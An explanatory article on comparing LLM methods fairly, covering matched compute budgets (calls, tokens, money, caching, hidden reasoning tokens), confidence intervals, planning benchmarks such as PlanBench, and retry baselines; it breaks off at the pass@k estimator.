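# Comparing LLM methods fairly: matched compute budgets and confidence intervals from few problems or runs

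## What is being compared, and two ways a comparison misleads

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a piece of text, and people can use one in many ways. A user can ask a question once, ask it twenty times and keep the most common answer, or have another program check each answer for mistakes and tell the model to fix them. Researchers compare such methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a rule for marking the answers. They normally conclude that the method with the highest score is the best, but the score alone is often not enough to justify that conclusion.

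Suppose that, in a typical comparison, a method that revises its plans with feedback solves 47 of 100 planning problems, while a single call to the same model solves 40. Feedback may well have improved the model's planning, but two other explanations also fit these results.

A comparison can mislead when one method uses more compute (computation) than the other. The revision method gets several tries at every problem it fails at first, while the single call gets one. Several tries will tend to beat one even if the feedback is useless, as long as something can recognise a correct plan.

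The other is chance. LLM output is partly random, and 100 problems is not a lot. Suppose the two methods were equally good, each with a 43.5% chance of solving any given problem. Toss a coin with that bias 100 times, then another 100 times, and the two counts of heads will differ by 7 or more in roughly one pair out of three. (Benchmark problems are not identical coins, since some are harder than others and both methods faced the same ones, but the coin gives the right feel for how small a gap of 7 is.)

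The two explanations need different remedies. Running both methods on 10,000 problems would almost eliminate the role of chance, but the revision method would still use more compute, so the result would be a very precise measurement of an unfair comparison. Making the comparison fair requires a matched-budget baseline, which is a simple method allowed as much compute as the method under test. Even with a perfectly matched baseline, a difference measured on only 100 problems could still be due to luck, so the comparison also needs statistics and more data.

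Extra compute can account for much of a method's apparent gain. *Evolving Deeper LLM Thinking* (Lee, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) tested Mind Evolution, a search method in which a model repeatedly recombines and refines a pool of candidate answers. On 180 travel-planning problems, one call to Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash solved 5.6%, while Mind Evolution with the same model solved 95.6%, a gain of 90 points. The paper also reports a simpler baseline, in which the model made up to 800 attempts at each problem until a checking program accepted an answer. This baseline solved 55.6%, so repetition alone can produce 50 of the 90 points. Without that result, readers might have credited the whole gain to evolutionary search.

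### Models, methods and configurations

An LLM reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same question can get different answers.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is choosing which block to move, with "red" at 60% and "yellow" at 40%. At a temperature of 1, those probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, "red" rises to 69%, and at 0.1, to 98%. Experimenters can't always use the same temperature for every model. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language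 Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, used 0.1 for every model except OpenAI's GPT-5, which accepts only 1.0.

Many recent models also write long intermediate reasoning before they answer, and these thinking tokens take compute like any others. In the same experiments, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 thinking tokens on a single problem. The compute used by one call therefore varies and can be large.

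The model is the trained network. A method is a way of using it, such as one call, voting, debate or revision with feedback. A configuration is everything that produces a score: the model and its exact version, the prompt, the method, the settings, the tools and the budget. Strictly speaking, only configurations have scores. In the experiment above, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 5.6% on travel planning in one configuration and 95.6% in another, and neither score means much without the rest of the configuration.

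A problem is one benchmark item, an attempt is one complete answer to one problem, and a run is one pass of a configuration over the whole set of problems. In the invented example, a run of the single call consists of one attempt at each of 100 problems. A method that tries each problem up to 15 times could make 1,500 attempts in one run, but still at only 100 problems. The extra attempts are good evidence about those 100 problems but much weaker evidence about problems outside the set.

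The solve rate is the share of problems solved. Planning papers usually report the number solved and call it "coverage", which means something else in statistics.

### What a planning problem looks like

Planning, in the technical sense, means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. In a toy delivery problem, a package and a truck are in Paris and the goal is to have the package in London. One plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it. The order matters because if the truck drives to London first, the package is still in Paris and can't be loaded.

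Block stacking is the classic example, and *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) includes a useful case. A red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block sits on an orange one, and the blue and orange blocks are on the table. The goal is to get the orange block on top of the red one using a single hand, which starts empty. Four actions are enough: unstack the yellow block, put it down, pick up the orange block, and stack it on the red one. OpenAI's GPT-4 found a plan with six actions, because it also took the red block off the blue one and put it on the table unnecessarily. Both plans are valid, but only the four-action plan would pass a test that asks for the shortest plan.

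Every action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. Researchers write these down in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A domain file lists the kinds of facts and the available actions. A second file gives the objects, the starting state and the goal of one particular problem. In PDDL, picking up a block looks like this:

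```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?b)
  :precondition (and (clear ?b) (on-table ?b) (hand-empty))
  :effect (and (holding ?b)
               (not (clear ?b))
               (not (on-table ?b))
               (not (hand-empty))))
```

The block must be on the table with nothing on top of it, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards, the hand holds the block, and those three facts are no longer true.

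Checking a plan is then mechanical, and the standard program for it is VAL (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004). It began as a way to check the several thousand plans that entrants produced in the third International Planning Competition. For a simple plan, VAL starts from the initial state and takes the actions in order. It checks that the first action's preconditions hold, deletes the facts that the action makes false, adds the ones it makes true, and moves on to the next action with the updated state. A plan is executable if no precondition fails, and valid if the last state also satisfies the goal.

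A plan can fail in two ways. If it begins by picking up the orange block, it fails at step one because the yellow block is still on top. If it only removes the yellow block, it runs without error but doesn't reach the goal. VAL reports which failure occurred and where, and a revision method can use that report as feedback. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) gave GPT-4 this kind of feedback, listing only the first error in some trials and all errors in others.

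Planning is a convenient area for studying fair comparison because no human or second model has to judge whether a plan works. The verifier VAL checks this, and it is sound, meaning that it never accepts an invalid plan. But VAL can only check formal plans, and models often answer in English, so another program has to translate their answers. PlanBench counts an answer as wrong if its software can't extract a plan from it, so a configuration can lose points for its formatting.

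### PlanBench, TravelPlanner and Natural Plan

PlanBench is the most formal of the three benchmarks that come up most often. Its prompts describe the permitted actions in English, show a solved example and pose a new problem. Its eight kinds of test include writing a valid plan, finding an optimal plan, spotting the flaw in a bad plan and replanning after an unexpected change. The original release has 600 block-stacking problems and 285 logistics problems, in which trucks and planes move packages. It also has versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of objects and actions. This renaming affects a language model that relies on what it has read about blocks, but not a conventional planning program.

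The tasks in *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) are closer to office work. The benchmark contains 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days, each with a budget and sometimes further demands about rooms, food or transport. In the full version, the model has to look up flights, hotels and restaurants with six search tools. Lee and colleagues used an easier mode that supplies this information in advance, so their scores shouldn't be compared with scores from the full version. A plan passes only if it meets every stated demand and follows eight common-sense rules, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice. When the benchmark came out, GPT-4 produced passing plans for 0.6% of requests.

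*NATURAL PLAN* (Zheng, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) puts all the needed data in the prompt, so the model doesn't have to search for it. The benchmark has 1,600 trip problems, 1,000 about meeting friends around a city and 1,000 about finding a free slot in people's calendars. One trip problem asks for a 14-day plan in Europe with seven days in Reykjavik, four in London and five in Bucharest. The traveller has to meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14, and the only direct flights are between Reykjavik and London and between London and Bucharest. The answer is Reykjavik, London, Bucharest, with each travel day counting for both cities. The marking program requires the model's plan to match a stored solution exactly. This is reasonable for trips and calendars, because those problems have constraints added to leave only one right answer.

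In the standard test that Zheng and colleagues ran in 2024, with five solved examples in the prompt, the best of five models solved 34.8% of the trip problems. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 98.4% for Gemini 3 Flash with an ordinary prompt, and about 97% or better on each of four PlanBench tasks. Benchmarks with scores this high are poor for comparing methods, because when one call already solves 97 problems in 100, a better method can solve at most three more.

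In the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% on the trip problems. That is hard to believe when another strong model solves nearly all of them. La Malfa and colleagues used another language model, not exact matching or a program like VAL, to compare each answer with the stored solution, and they themselves warn that such judges are brittle. The grading or the format of the answers seems at least as likely to explain the low score as a real weakness at itineraries.

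Corrêa and colleagues generated 360 harder problems, including block-stacking problems with up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of the 360, and the best conventional planner they tested solved 234, so a better method could still score higher.

### What a 95% confidence interval means

The single call described earlier solved 40 of 100 problems. Readers usually want to know its true solve rate, the share that the configuration would solve across all problems of that kind, and 40% is an estimate of that rate. A confidence interval gives a range around the estimate. For 40 out of 100, a common formula gives about 31% to 50%.

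The "95%" describes the procedure that produced the range. If many laboratories each drew their own 100 problems from the same source, tested the same configuration and computed an interval in the same way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true solve rate. No laboratory could tell from its own data whether its interval was among the 5% or so that missed.

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval is how often the procedure produces a range that contains the true rate. It is commonly misread as the chance that the true rate lies in one particular range, such as 31% to 50%. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, list this among 25 common errors. The true rate is a fixed number, so it is either in that range or not. If a later test on 50,000 fresh problems put it at 52%, the first interval would have missed it, and the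 data alone would never have justified giving that interval a 95% chance of being right. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* traces the mistake to confusing what is known before seeing the data (the procedure usually works) with what is known afterwards about one particular range. Computing a range that does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate requires added assumptions about which solve rates were plausible before the test.

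Even researchers often misinterpret confidence intervals. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people interpret statistics. In one, 562 Dutch students and researchers judged six false statements about a confidence interval, and only about 2% recognised all six as false. Experience made essentially no difference. Critics have objected to the questionnaire's design, but studies that asked different questions also found a lot of confusion.

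Two methods may really differ even if their confidence intervals overlap. In the invented result, the interval for 47 out of 100 is about 38% to 57%, which overlaps the interval for 40. Greenland and colleagues show that this can happen even when, according to a proper test, the difference would be unlikely by chance alone. A comparison of two methods therefore needs a confidence interval for the difference between them.

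### Three choices to make before any run

The 95% in a 95% confidence interval holds only if the interval's assumptions do. Greenland and colleagues stress one that people forget, which is that nobody picked the result because of how it came out. A researcher who tries five prompts, or three ways of measuring the budget, and reports the most flattering combination has broken that assumption, and the formula doesn't correct for this. Researchers can guard against the problem by settling the claim, the budget and the population before running anything.

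The right baseline depends on the claim. With enough problems, the invented result of 47 against 40 could support the claim that revision with feedback solves more problems than one call. Adding more problems still wouldn't support the stronger claim that feedback helps, because the comparison never gave the model extra tries without feedback.

A budget needs a unit, such as calls, tokens or dollars, and the choice of unit can change which method used more. In the travel-planning experiments of Lee and colleagues, repeated independent tries averaged 472 calls per problem, while a method that revised its answers step by step averaged 280. But the revising method cost more, $2.75 per problem against $0.47, because it kept feeding long histories back into the model. Someone who picks the unit after seeing these figures can make either method appear to have used more.

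The population is the set of problems that the claim is about. If it is just the 100 problems in the file, the only chance variation that matters is run noise, the variation between runs of the same configuration on the same problems. Most claims are broader, covering block stacking in general or even "planning", so chance variation in which problems were included also matters. Corrêa and colleagues drew their new problems using the same ranges of sizes and settings as the 2023 planning competition, so their scores fairly clearly generalise to more problems from that generator. Extending a score on five-block puzzles to puzzles with 477 blocks requires a separate argument, which a confidence interval cannot supply.

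## Choosing and measuring the compute budget

A matched-budget baseline may use as much compute as the method under test, but that amount depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a revision method makes six calls on each planning problem, in which the model reads a total of 48,000 input tokens, including earlier plans and feedback, and writes 6,000 output tokens. In one ordinary call, the same model reads 3,000 tokens and writes 1,500. The simplest baseline repeats the ordinary call, so the evaluator must decide how many repeats match the revision method's budget.

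Money is one way to decide. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, write the cost of using a model as

```
c = α1 · n_I + α2 · n_O
```

where n_I and n_O are the numbers of input and output tokens, and α1 and α2 are their prices. Take $1 per million input tokens and $5 per million output tokens, which is what Anthropic charges for its small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The revision method then costs $0.048 + $0.030 = $0.078 per problem, and the ordinary call costs $0.003 + $0.0075 = $0.0105. The baseline can afford about seven attempts. Other units give different answers:

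| Unit | Revision method | One ordinary call | Attempts for the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output tokens | 6,000 | 1,500 | 4 |
| Calls | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Money | $0.078 | $0.0105 | 7.4 |
| Total tokens | 54,000 | 4,500 | 12 |

The revision method rereads its long history, while the baseline has no history to reread. Matching the two on output tokens therefore favors the revision method, because that count leaves out the rereading, and matching them on total tokens favors the baseline.

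The baseline can get even more attempts if the service allows several samples from one prompt, in which case Wang and colleagues count the input only once. With a 3,000-token prompt and 1,500-token answers, the baseline could then generate 34 answers if the budgets are matched by total tokens, or ten if they are matched by money.

### What each unit measures

Calls are easy to count, and a researcher can work out the number before starting. But calls vary enormously in size, so counting them favours methods that use a lot of text or thinking in each one. A single call can also set off extra model work, as in the "pro" mode described in OpenAI's guide to reasoning models, where the bill includes all of that work.

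Counting only output tokens suits questions about how much text a method generates. Output tokens cost more than input tokens, in large part because a model can process a whole prompt in parallel but generates one token at a time. This count favours methods with long inputs, such as debates and agents that reread search results, because it leaves out input tokens.

Wang and colleagues prefer total tokens, arguing that the unit is simple, reflects the computation involved and doesn't favour any particular model or provider. They add that it tracks monetary cost when input and output tokens have the same price, which they said was true of many services in 2024. Output tokens now cost more than input tokens on the leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists both OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.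 Counting all tokens equally therefore overstates the cost of long input histories. Total tokens are also awkward for comparing different models, because models divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic, for example, changed its tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7.

Thinking tokens are a narrower unit. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single call with systems of several cooperating calls, or "agents". They matched only thinking tokens, ignoring prompts and final answers. This isolates the reasoning, but it favours the multi-agent systems because it doesn't count the messages that agents exchange through prompts and answers. This bias works against Tran and Kiela's conclusion that a single agent usually does at least as well.

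Money is the natural unit for someone deciding what to buy. However, a comparison by money favours methods that are cheap at current prices, and prices change. The price of using a model also differs from the cost of the hardware, which matters when comparing closed and open models.

Elapsed time matters to a user who is waiting. Measuring it favours independent attempts, because they can run side by side, while a revision has to wait for the previous plan and its feedback. If the model writes 100 tokens per second, the six revision calls take at least 60 seconds, while twelve parallel attempts could finish in about 15. Token counts can't capture delay when one method runs in parallel and the other doesn't, although Wang and colleagues say they capture both delay and cost. Elapsed time also varies with how busy the provider's servers are.

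Counting arithmetic operations comes closest to measuring compute literally. A common approximation is two operations per token for each active parameter (an adjustable number in the network that is used for that token), plus extra for long prompts. A model with 8 billion active parameters needs about 16 billion operations per token. For any one model, operations are roughly proportional to total tokens, so the baseline again gets about 12 attempts. Unlike a token count, an operation count is higher per token for a large model than for a small one, so using it to match budgets favours small models. Companies rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so this unit is mostly practical for open ones.

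For two methods on the same model, total tokens is a reasonable main unit if the claim is about computation, and money is reasonable if the claim is about value to a buyer. Reporting calls, input tokens and output tokens separately lets readers calculate most of the other units. Better still, the researcher can run the baseline for 12 attempts. More attempts can't hurt a retry baseline with a sound verifier, so a revision method that beats 12 attempts would also beat 4, 6 or 7, whichever of those units is used to match the budgets.

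### How prompt caching changes the bill

The calculation above assumes that the provider processes every input token from scratch. With prompt caching, the provider stores its work on the beginning of a prompt and charges less when a later request starts with the same text. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic charges $1.25 per million tokens to store a prompt and $0.10 to reuse it, compared with $1 for normal input.

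Revision benefits from caching because each prompt repeats the last one and adds to it. If the six prompts have 3,000, 5,000, 7,000, 9,000, 11,000 and 13,000 tokens (48,000 in total) and all are long enough to cache, only 13,000 of those tokens are new and the other 35,000 are repeats. Caching then cuts the input cost from $0.048 to about $0.020, and the total from $0.078 to about $0.050.

At the uncached price of $0.0105 per attempt, the baseline would now get fewer than five attempts. But it can use the cache too, since every attempt begins with the same 3,000 tokens. Its first attempt then costs $0.01125 and each later one $0.0078, so six attempts also cost about $0.050. If the discount applied only to the baseline, it would get more than nine attempts. Matching total tokens still gives the baseline 12 attempts, because caching changes the price of tokens without changing how many are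 used.

Caching also makes the bill depend on small details of the experiment. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI caches only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens. The cheaper of Anthropic's two cache options lasts five minutes, so the cache could expire while a slow verifier runs. Changing a Claude model's effort level between calls also discards the cached work. In an example from Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the second request reuses 3,546 cached tokens, and the third, at a different effort level, has to store them again. A paper is easier to interpret if it gives costs with and without caching.

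### Which calls and tokens to count

The budget should cover all the compute a method uses to produce its answer. This includes the tokens of any model that criticises drafts or chooses among candidates, but not those of a judge that only marks the final answers, because that judge is part of the benchmark.

These extra calls can use many tokens. Simhadri (2026), in *What Moves the Pareto Frontier in Tool-Using Agents?*, counted every model call made by several kinds of agent. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from different documents, a basic agent averaged 9,162 tokens per question, so three independent tries should use about 27,500. A version that took a vote among three tries used 27,846, including a small call to group equivalent answers. Another version used 35,398 because it made an extra call to read all three transcripts and write a combined answer. That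 call apparently used nearly as many tokens as another try.

Checking also uses compute. VAL uses no model tokens and only a little processor time, so logging how often the method runs it is enough. When a model does the checking, its tokens belong in the budget, and listing them separately helps. Wang and colleagues do this for Tree of Thoughts, a method that explores branching partial solutions, by splitting its budget into one part for proposing steps and another for evaluating them.

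An experiment can also understate how much compute a method needs if it uses the answer key to decide when to stop. Simhadri tested a version of Reflexion, in which an agent tries again after a written critique, and ended the retries as soon as an answer was correct. Even so, Reflexion used 5.08 times as many tokens as the basic agent on HotPotQA. Simhadri treats that as a lower bound, because real users have no answer key. Planning experiments can avoid this problem, since VAL can check a proposed plan using only the plan and the problem.

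Failed calls also count toward the compute budget. OpenAI warns that a model can reach its token limit while still reasoning, in which case the customer pays but gets no visible answer. *thinkingLevel*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a 42-token prompt that used 63,853 thinking tokens at the "low" setting and returned nothing. A researcher who deletes such calls as errors may leave the most expensive calls in the experiment out of the compute total.

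Long conversations need particular care because each new call may include everything that came before. Wang and colleagues compared a three-round debate among six agents, which takes 18 calls, with 20 independent samples. The numbers of calls are similar, but the debate uses many more tokens because the agents reread the discussion in each new round. Hidden reasoning can also add to the history. Anthropic bills earlier thinking as input if it stays in the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models keep available reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its earlier models drop it, so the same revision method can have different input costs on two OpenAI models.

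### Equal caps and equal spending

Researchers often match budgets by setting a cap, a limit that neither configuration may exceed. Equal caps don't guarantee equal spending. Tran and Kiela gave the same caps to a single agent and to an ensemble, which splits the cap among several independent workers and has a judge choose an answer. With the open model Qwen3-30B on a set of multi-step questions called FRAMES, average use of thinking tokens was:

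| Cap | Single agent | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 500 | 474 | 500 |
| 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,103 | 1,964 |
| 5,000 | 1,260 | 4,009 |
| 10,000 | 1,307 | 5,571 |

At low caps, the single agent and the ensemble both used nearly all the tokens they were allowed. At the highest cap, the single agent typically finished reasoning long before the limit, but every worker in the ensemble did its own reasoning, and together they used more than four times as many tokens. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that they set only an upper limit. The imbalance barely weakens their conclusion, because the single agent matched the ensemble's accuracy with fewer tokens. If the ensemble had been more accurate, its extra tokens would have been an obvious explanation.

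Retry baselines have the same problem because they stop when they succeed. In Lee and colleagues' travel-planning experiment, the baseline averaged well below its cap of 800 attempts. If a retry baseline with a cap of six solves 40 of 100 problems on the first attempt and never solves the other 60, it averages four attempts per problem. It would need a cap of about nine to average six.

An equal cap makes sense when users care about the most compute any one problem can use. Equal average compute is better for ruling out extra compute as the explanation for a higher score. The researcher can find a cap that gives the right average by trying the baseline on problems outside the test set. Reporting the median and maximum also helps, since a few very hard problems can dominate the average.

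### Requested thinking budgets and actual use

Tran and Kiela also tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which let the user request a number of thinking tokens. On MuSiQue, another set of multi-step questions, they requested 10,000 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash in a single call. Google's service reported an average of 1,687. The returned thinking text contained only 251 words, which they estimate at 359 tokens. They describe the reported count as inflated by a factor of 4.7 and suggest that it may include steps that don't appear in the text. They conclude that neither count allows a direct comparison, so they match configurations by the budget requested.

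According to Google's documentation, the visible text is only a summary, while the reported count covers the full reasoning, which customers pay for. So 1,687 is probably close to what the model used, and 359 is the length of the summary.

This would also explain two other patterns in Tran and Kiela's data. When they raised the requested budget from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens, the visible text stayed at around 350 tokens, but the reported count rose from 637 to 1,687. At 10,000, a system of agents working in sequence had almost the same reported count as the single agent, 1,681, but returned 977 tokens of visible thinking. Each call returns its own summary, so judging by the visible text, the sequential system would seem to have reasoned almost three times as much.

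Requested budgets aren't a good measure of tokens used either. Google's developer guide says the model may go over or under the requested budget, although Google Cloud describes the same setting as an upper limit. The setting also has a minimum, which is 128 tokens per call for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Tran and Kiela's debate system has two answers and two critiques. If these share a total of 100 or 500 tokens equally, each gets 25 or 125, both below the minimum. That probably explains why the debate averaged 310 reported thinking tokens on MuSiQue at both settings. The single agent averaged only 84 at the 100-token setting, so the two methods weren't matched there.

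Matching methods by the thinking budget requested is becoming impossible. For Gemini 3 models, Google recommends levels such as "low" and "high" instead of a numeric budget. Claude 5 and later models reject any request that sets a thinking budget, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. OpenAI offers effort levels, which guide the model without fixing how much it thinks. Anthropic and OpenAI enforce a hard limit on each request, but it covers thinking and the answer together, so a low limit can cut off the answer. OpenAI suggests initially reserving at least 25,000 tokens for both. For the newest closed models, the practical approach is to run each configuration and match them by what they actually used.

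### Logging hidden reasoning

All three companies report how many reasoning tokens a call used, even though they don't show the reasoning itself. They arrange the numbers differently:

| Provider | Field for hidden reasoning | How to get total output |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `output_tokens_details.reasoning_tokens` | Use `output_tokens`, which already includes it |
| Anthropic | `output_tokens_details.thinking_tokens` | Use `output_tokens`, which already includes it |
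| Google | `thoughtsTokenCount` | Add it to `candidatesTokenCount` |

OpenAI and Anthropic already include reasoning tokens in their output counts, so adding them again would count them twice. Google reports them separately, so its total is correct only if they are added to output.

Input tokens are also easy to miscount, because providers report them differently. OpenAI includes cached tokens in its input total, as an answer on its forum explains under the question *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*. Anthropic lists them separately. In the second request of its caching example, `input_tokens` is 1,062, but the input also included 3,546 cached tokens, for a total of 4,608.

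Sometimes the reasoning count is missing. *No access to reasoning_tokens via Gemini API's OpenAI compatible layer*, a post by a developer using Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface, shows a usage record with 15 prompt tokens, 18 completion tokens and a total of 175. The other 142 tokens were presumably hidden reasoning. Another post, *Gemini-3.1-pro-preview*, reports that the count disappeared at the "low" thinking level but not at the higher ones. It is therefore safest to save the provider's whole usage record for every call, along with the model version, the effort setting, the purpose of the call and the reason it stopped. The researcher can then check the totals against the bill.

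Estimating tokens from the text is a poor substitute for counting them, even when none are hidden. In *BUDGETBENCH*, Rao and Jaggi (2026) used an approximate token counter in an early test of memory methods and found that it undercounted some prompts. They therefore decided not to rely on that test's figures for how often methods exceeded the limit.

### Solve rate against budget

With a complete log, a researcher can plot the solve rate at many budgets, which can show differences that a single matched comparison would miss. Wang and colleagues plot accuracy against both calls and tokens. In their six-agent debate, the first round consists of six independent answers, so the debate is identical to self-consistency for the first six calls. After that, its accuracy improves more slowly than self-consistency's. The two methods would therefore tie in a comparison at six calls, but self-consistency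 would be ahead at 18.

The ranking of two methods can reverse as the budget changes. On FRAMES with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Tran and Kiela's debate system scored 64.9% and the single agent 36.8% at a requested budget of 100 thinking tokens. At 2,000 tokens, the debate system scored 66.0% and the single agent 70.0%. Part of the gap at 100 tokens may come from the minimum of 128 tokens per call, since the debate system actually used 317 tokens and the single agent 84.

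For a retry baseline, one long run is enough to draw the whole curve of problems solved against compute budget. At each budget, the researcher counts the problems for which the verifier accepted a plan within that budget. The same works for a revision method if its behavior doesn't depend on the limit. An ensemble that divides its budget among workers in advance needs a new run at every budget, because changing the budget changes how much compute each worker gets.

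Curves with a budget on the horizontal axis can measure different things. Simhadri sorts the problems by how much budget each one used, starting with the least, and plots how many the agent could finish with a given total for the whole set. This overstates performance at small budgets, because nobody knows beforehand which problems will use the least. Rao and Jaggi limit the input to each call, at five levels from about 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. An agent can stay under such a limit on every call and still use an enormous number of tokens on the whole problem. Their rule of reporting every method at every budget, including the cases where it failed to stay within the limit, is useful for any kind of curve.

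Researchers should choose the main budget before the run, even if they plot a curve of results against budget. If one method is ahead at every budget, the result doesn't depend on that choice. If the curves cross, researchers should report the approximate budget where they do, because which method is better depends on how much compute the user has.

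## Building retry and self-consistency baselines

Once the budget is set, the researcher has to decide how the baseline will use it. The revision method in the last section's example used 54,000 tokens per problem, enough for 12 ordinary calls of 4,500 tokens each. Those calls produce 12 plans, but the benchmark grades only one, so the baseline needs a rule for choosing. It can submit the first plan that a verifier accepts, the most common plan, or the plan that a scoring program rates highest. Alternatively, it can make a single attempt and use the whole budget for thinking.

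### Giving the baseline the same information

The baseline should get the same information as the method under test. Suppose the verifier VAL checks every plan that the revision method writes, and the method stops as soon as VAL accepts one. A vote among 12 unchecked plans is a weak baseline, because the most common plan may be invalid even when one of the 12 is valid. If revision beats the vote, the whole improvement may come from the verifier. A fair baseline would also use VAL, generating new plans from scratch until VAL accepts one.

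The same rule can also keep a baseline from being unfairly strong. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) gave models planning tasks in English and, in one part of the study, checked each finished plan once against a hidden PDDL model. The prompting strategies in that part never received the checker's verdict, so a baseline that retried until the checker accepted a plan would have used feedback that they didn't have. Self-consistency voting is a fair baseline only when the method gets no verdicts either.

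| What the method under test gets | Fair baseline |
|---|---|
| A verifier's verdict on each answer | Retry with the same verifier |
| A score for each candidate answer | Best-of-N with the same scorer |
| Only the problem | Self-consistency, one longer attempt, or both |

A retry baseline uses only VAL's verdict and ignores its error reports. This is fair when the claim is that the content of the feedback helps, because that content is what is being tested. If the claim is that one way of using the reports works better than another, both methods should get the reports.

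Intermediate baselines can also be worth running. Besides giving error reports, Stechly and colleagues tried telling the model only that its last plan was wrong, and repeating the original prompt with no history. The first of these still shows the model its earlier failures, so comparing it with the error reports isolates the effect of the feedback's content, and comparing it with the repeated prompt isolates the effect of the history.

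Checks also provide information. In the example, revision gets six checks and the baseline gets up to 12. The difference hardly matters with VAL, which takes little compute to run. If a check means running the plan on a real robot, both configurations should get the same number of checks, even if the baseline then has tokens left over.

### Retry with a verifier

1. Choose the prompt, temperature and cap using development problems, which are problems kept out of the test set.
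2. Send the prompt in a fresh conversation that contains no earlier attempts.
3. Run the verifier on the answer. If it accepts, submit that answer and stop.
4. If it rejects, add the attempt's tokens to the total and return to step 2, provided the budget allows another attempt.
5. If the budget runs out, submit the answer chosen by a fallback rule.

The fallback rule matters only if the verifier sometimes rejects correct answers, as an unreliable one does. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) uses the answer with the highest average log-probability, a measure of how likely the text is under the model. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) keeps the last attempt. Either is reasonable as long as the method under test has an equally good fallback.

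A researcher who wants results at many budgets can skip the early stopping and generate a fixed pool of attempts. Galanti and colleagues generated 50 programs for each coding task and used those 50 to calculate the expected score at every smaller number of attempts. Their curves therefore show the effect of more attempts without the noise that a new run at each point would add. They also used one set of tests to choose a program and a separate, hidden set to score it.

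When a budget covers the whole benchmark instead of each problem, the order of the attempts matters. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested a rule that keeps trying one problem until it succeeds before moving to the next. It reports that, with a perfect verifier and as many total attempts as problems, this rule solved only 33.6% of 1,319 school maths problems, because hard problems used up attempts that easier ones needed. A baseline with a shared budget should try every problem once before retrying the failures.

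Simple retry baselines drew attention in 2024 through a dispute about coding agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, tested three of them on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. Each baseline ran the example tests that came with the problem and tried again after a failure:

- Retry called the same model up to five times at temperature 0.
- Warming did the same but gradually raised the temperature from 0 to 0.5.
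- Escalation began with a small, cheap model, Llama-3 8B, and moved to more expensive ones, ending with GPT-4.

Warming was about as accurate as the best of the complex agents, which debugged their code, reflected on failures or searched among alternatives. Two of those agents cost over 50% more than warming, and a third cost over 50 times more. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that proposed a complex agent and compared it with any of the three baselines on HumanEval.

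Those models are long out of date, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that elaborate agents might still help on harder programming tasks. The baselines are still useful, though. Galanti and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter coding model with eight attempts matched a single attempt by a 32-billion-parameter model on one benchmark and beat it on three others. Retry and warming are suitable baselines when every method uses the same model. Escalation brings in other models, so it is a suitable baseline for systems that also mix models.

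### How many problems retrying should solve

If a verifier accepts every valid plan and no invalid ones, retrying solves a problem whenever at least one attempt is valid. Let *p* be the probability that one attempt succeeds. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. The chance of at least one success is therefore

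```
pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

With *p* = 0.3 and five attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so pass@5 is 83%.

In practice, *p* is unknown, and the researcher has only *m* attempts at the problem, *c* of them successful. Using *c*/*m* as the estimate of *p* in the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. For example, if *p* = 0.5, the true pass@2 is 75%. If the researcher estimates it from two attempts, there is a 25% chance that both fail and the estimate is 0%, a 50% chance that one succeeds and the estimate is 75%, and a 25% chance that both succeed and the estimate is 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%.

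Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave an estimator without this bias:

```
pass@k ≈ 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)
```

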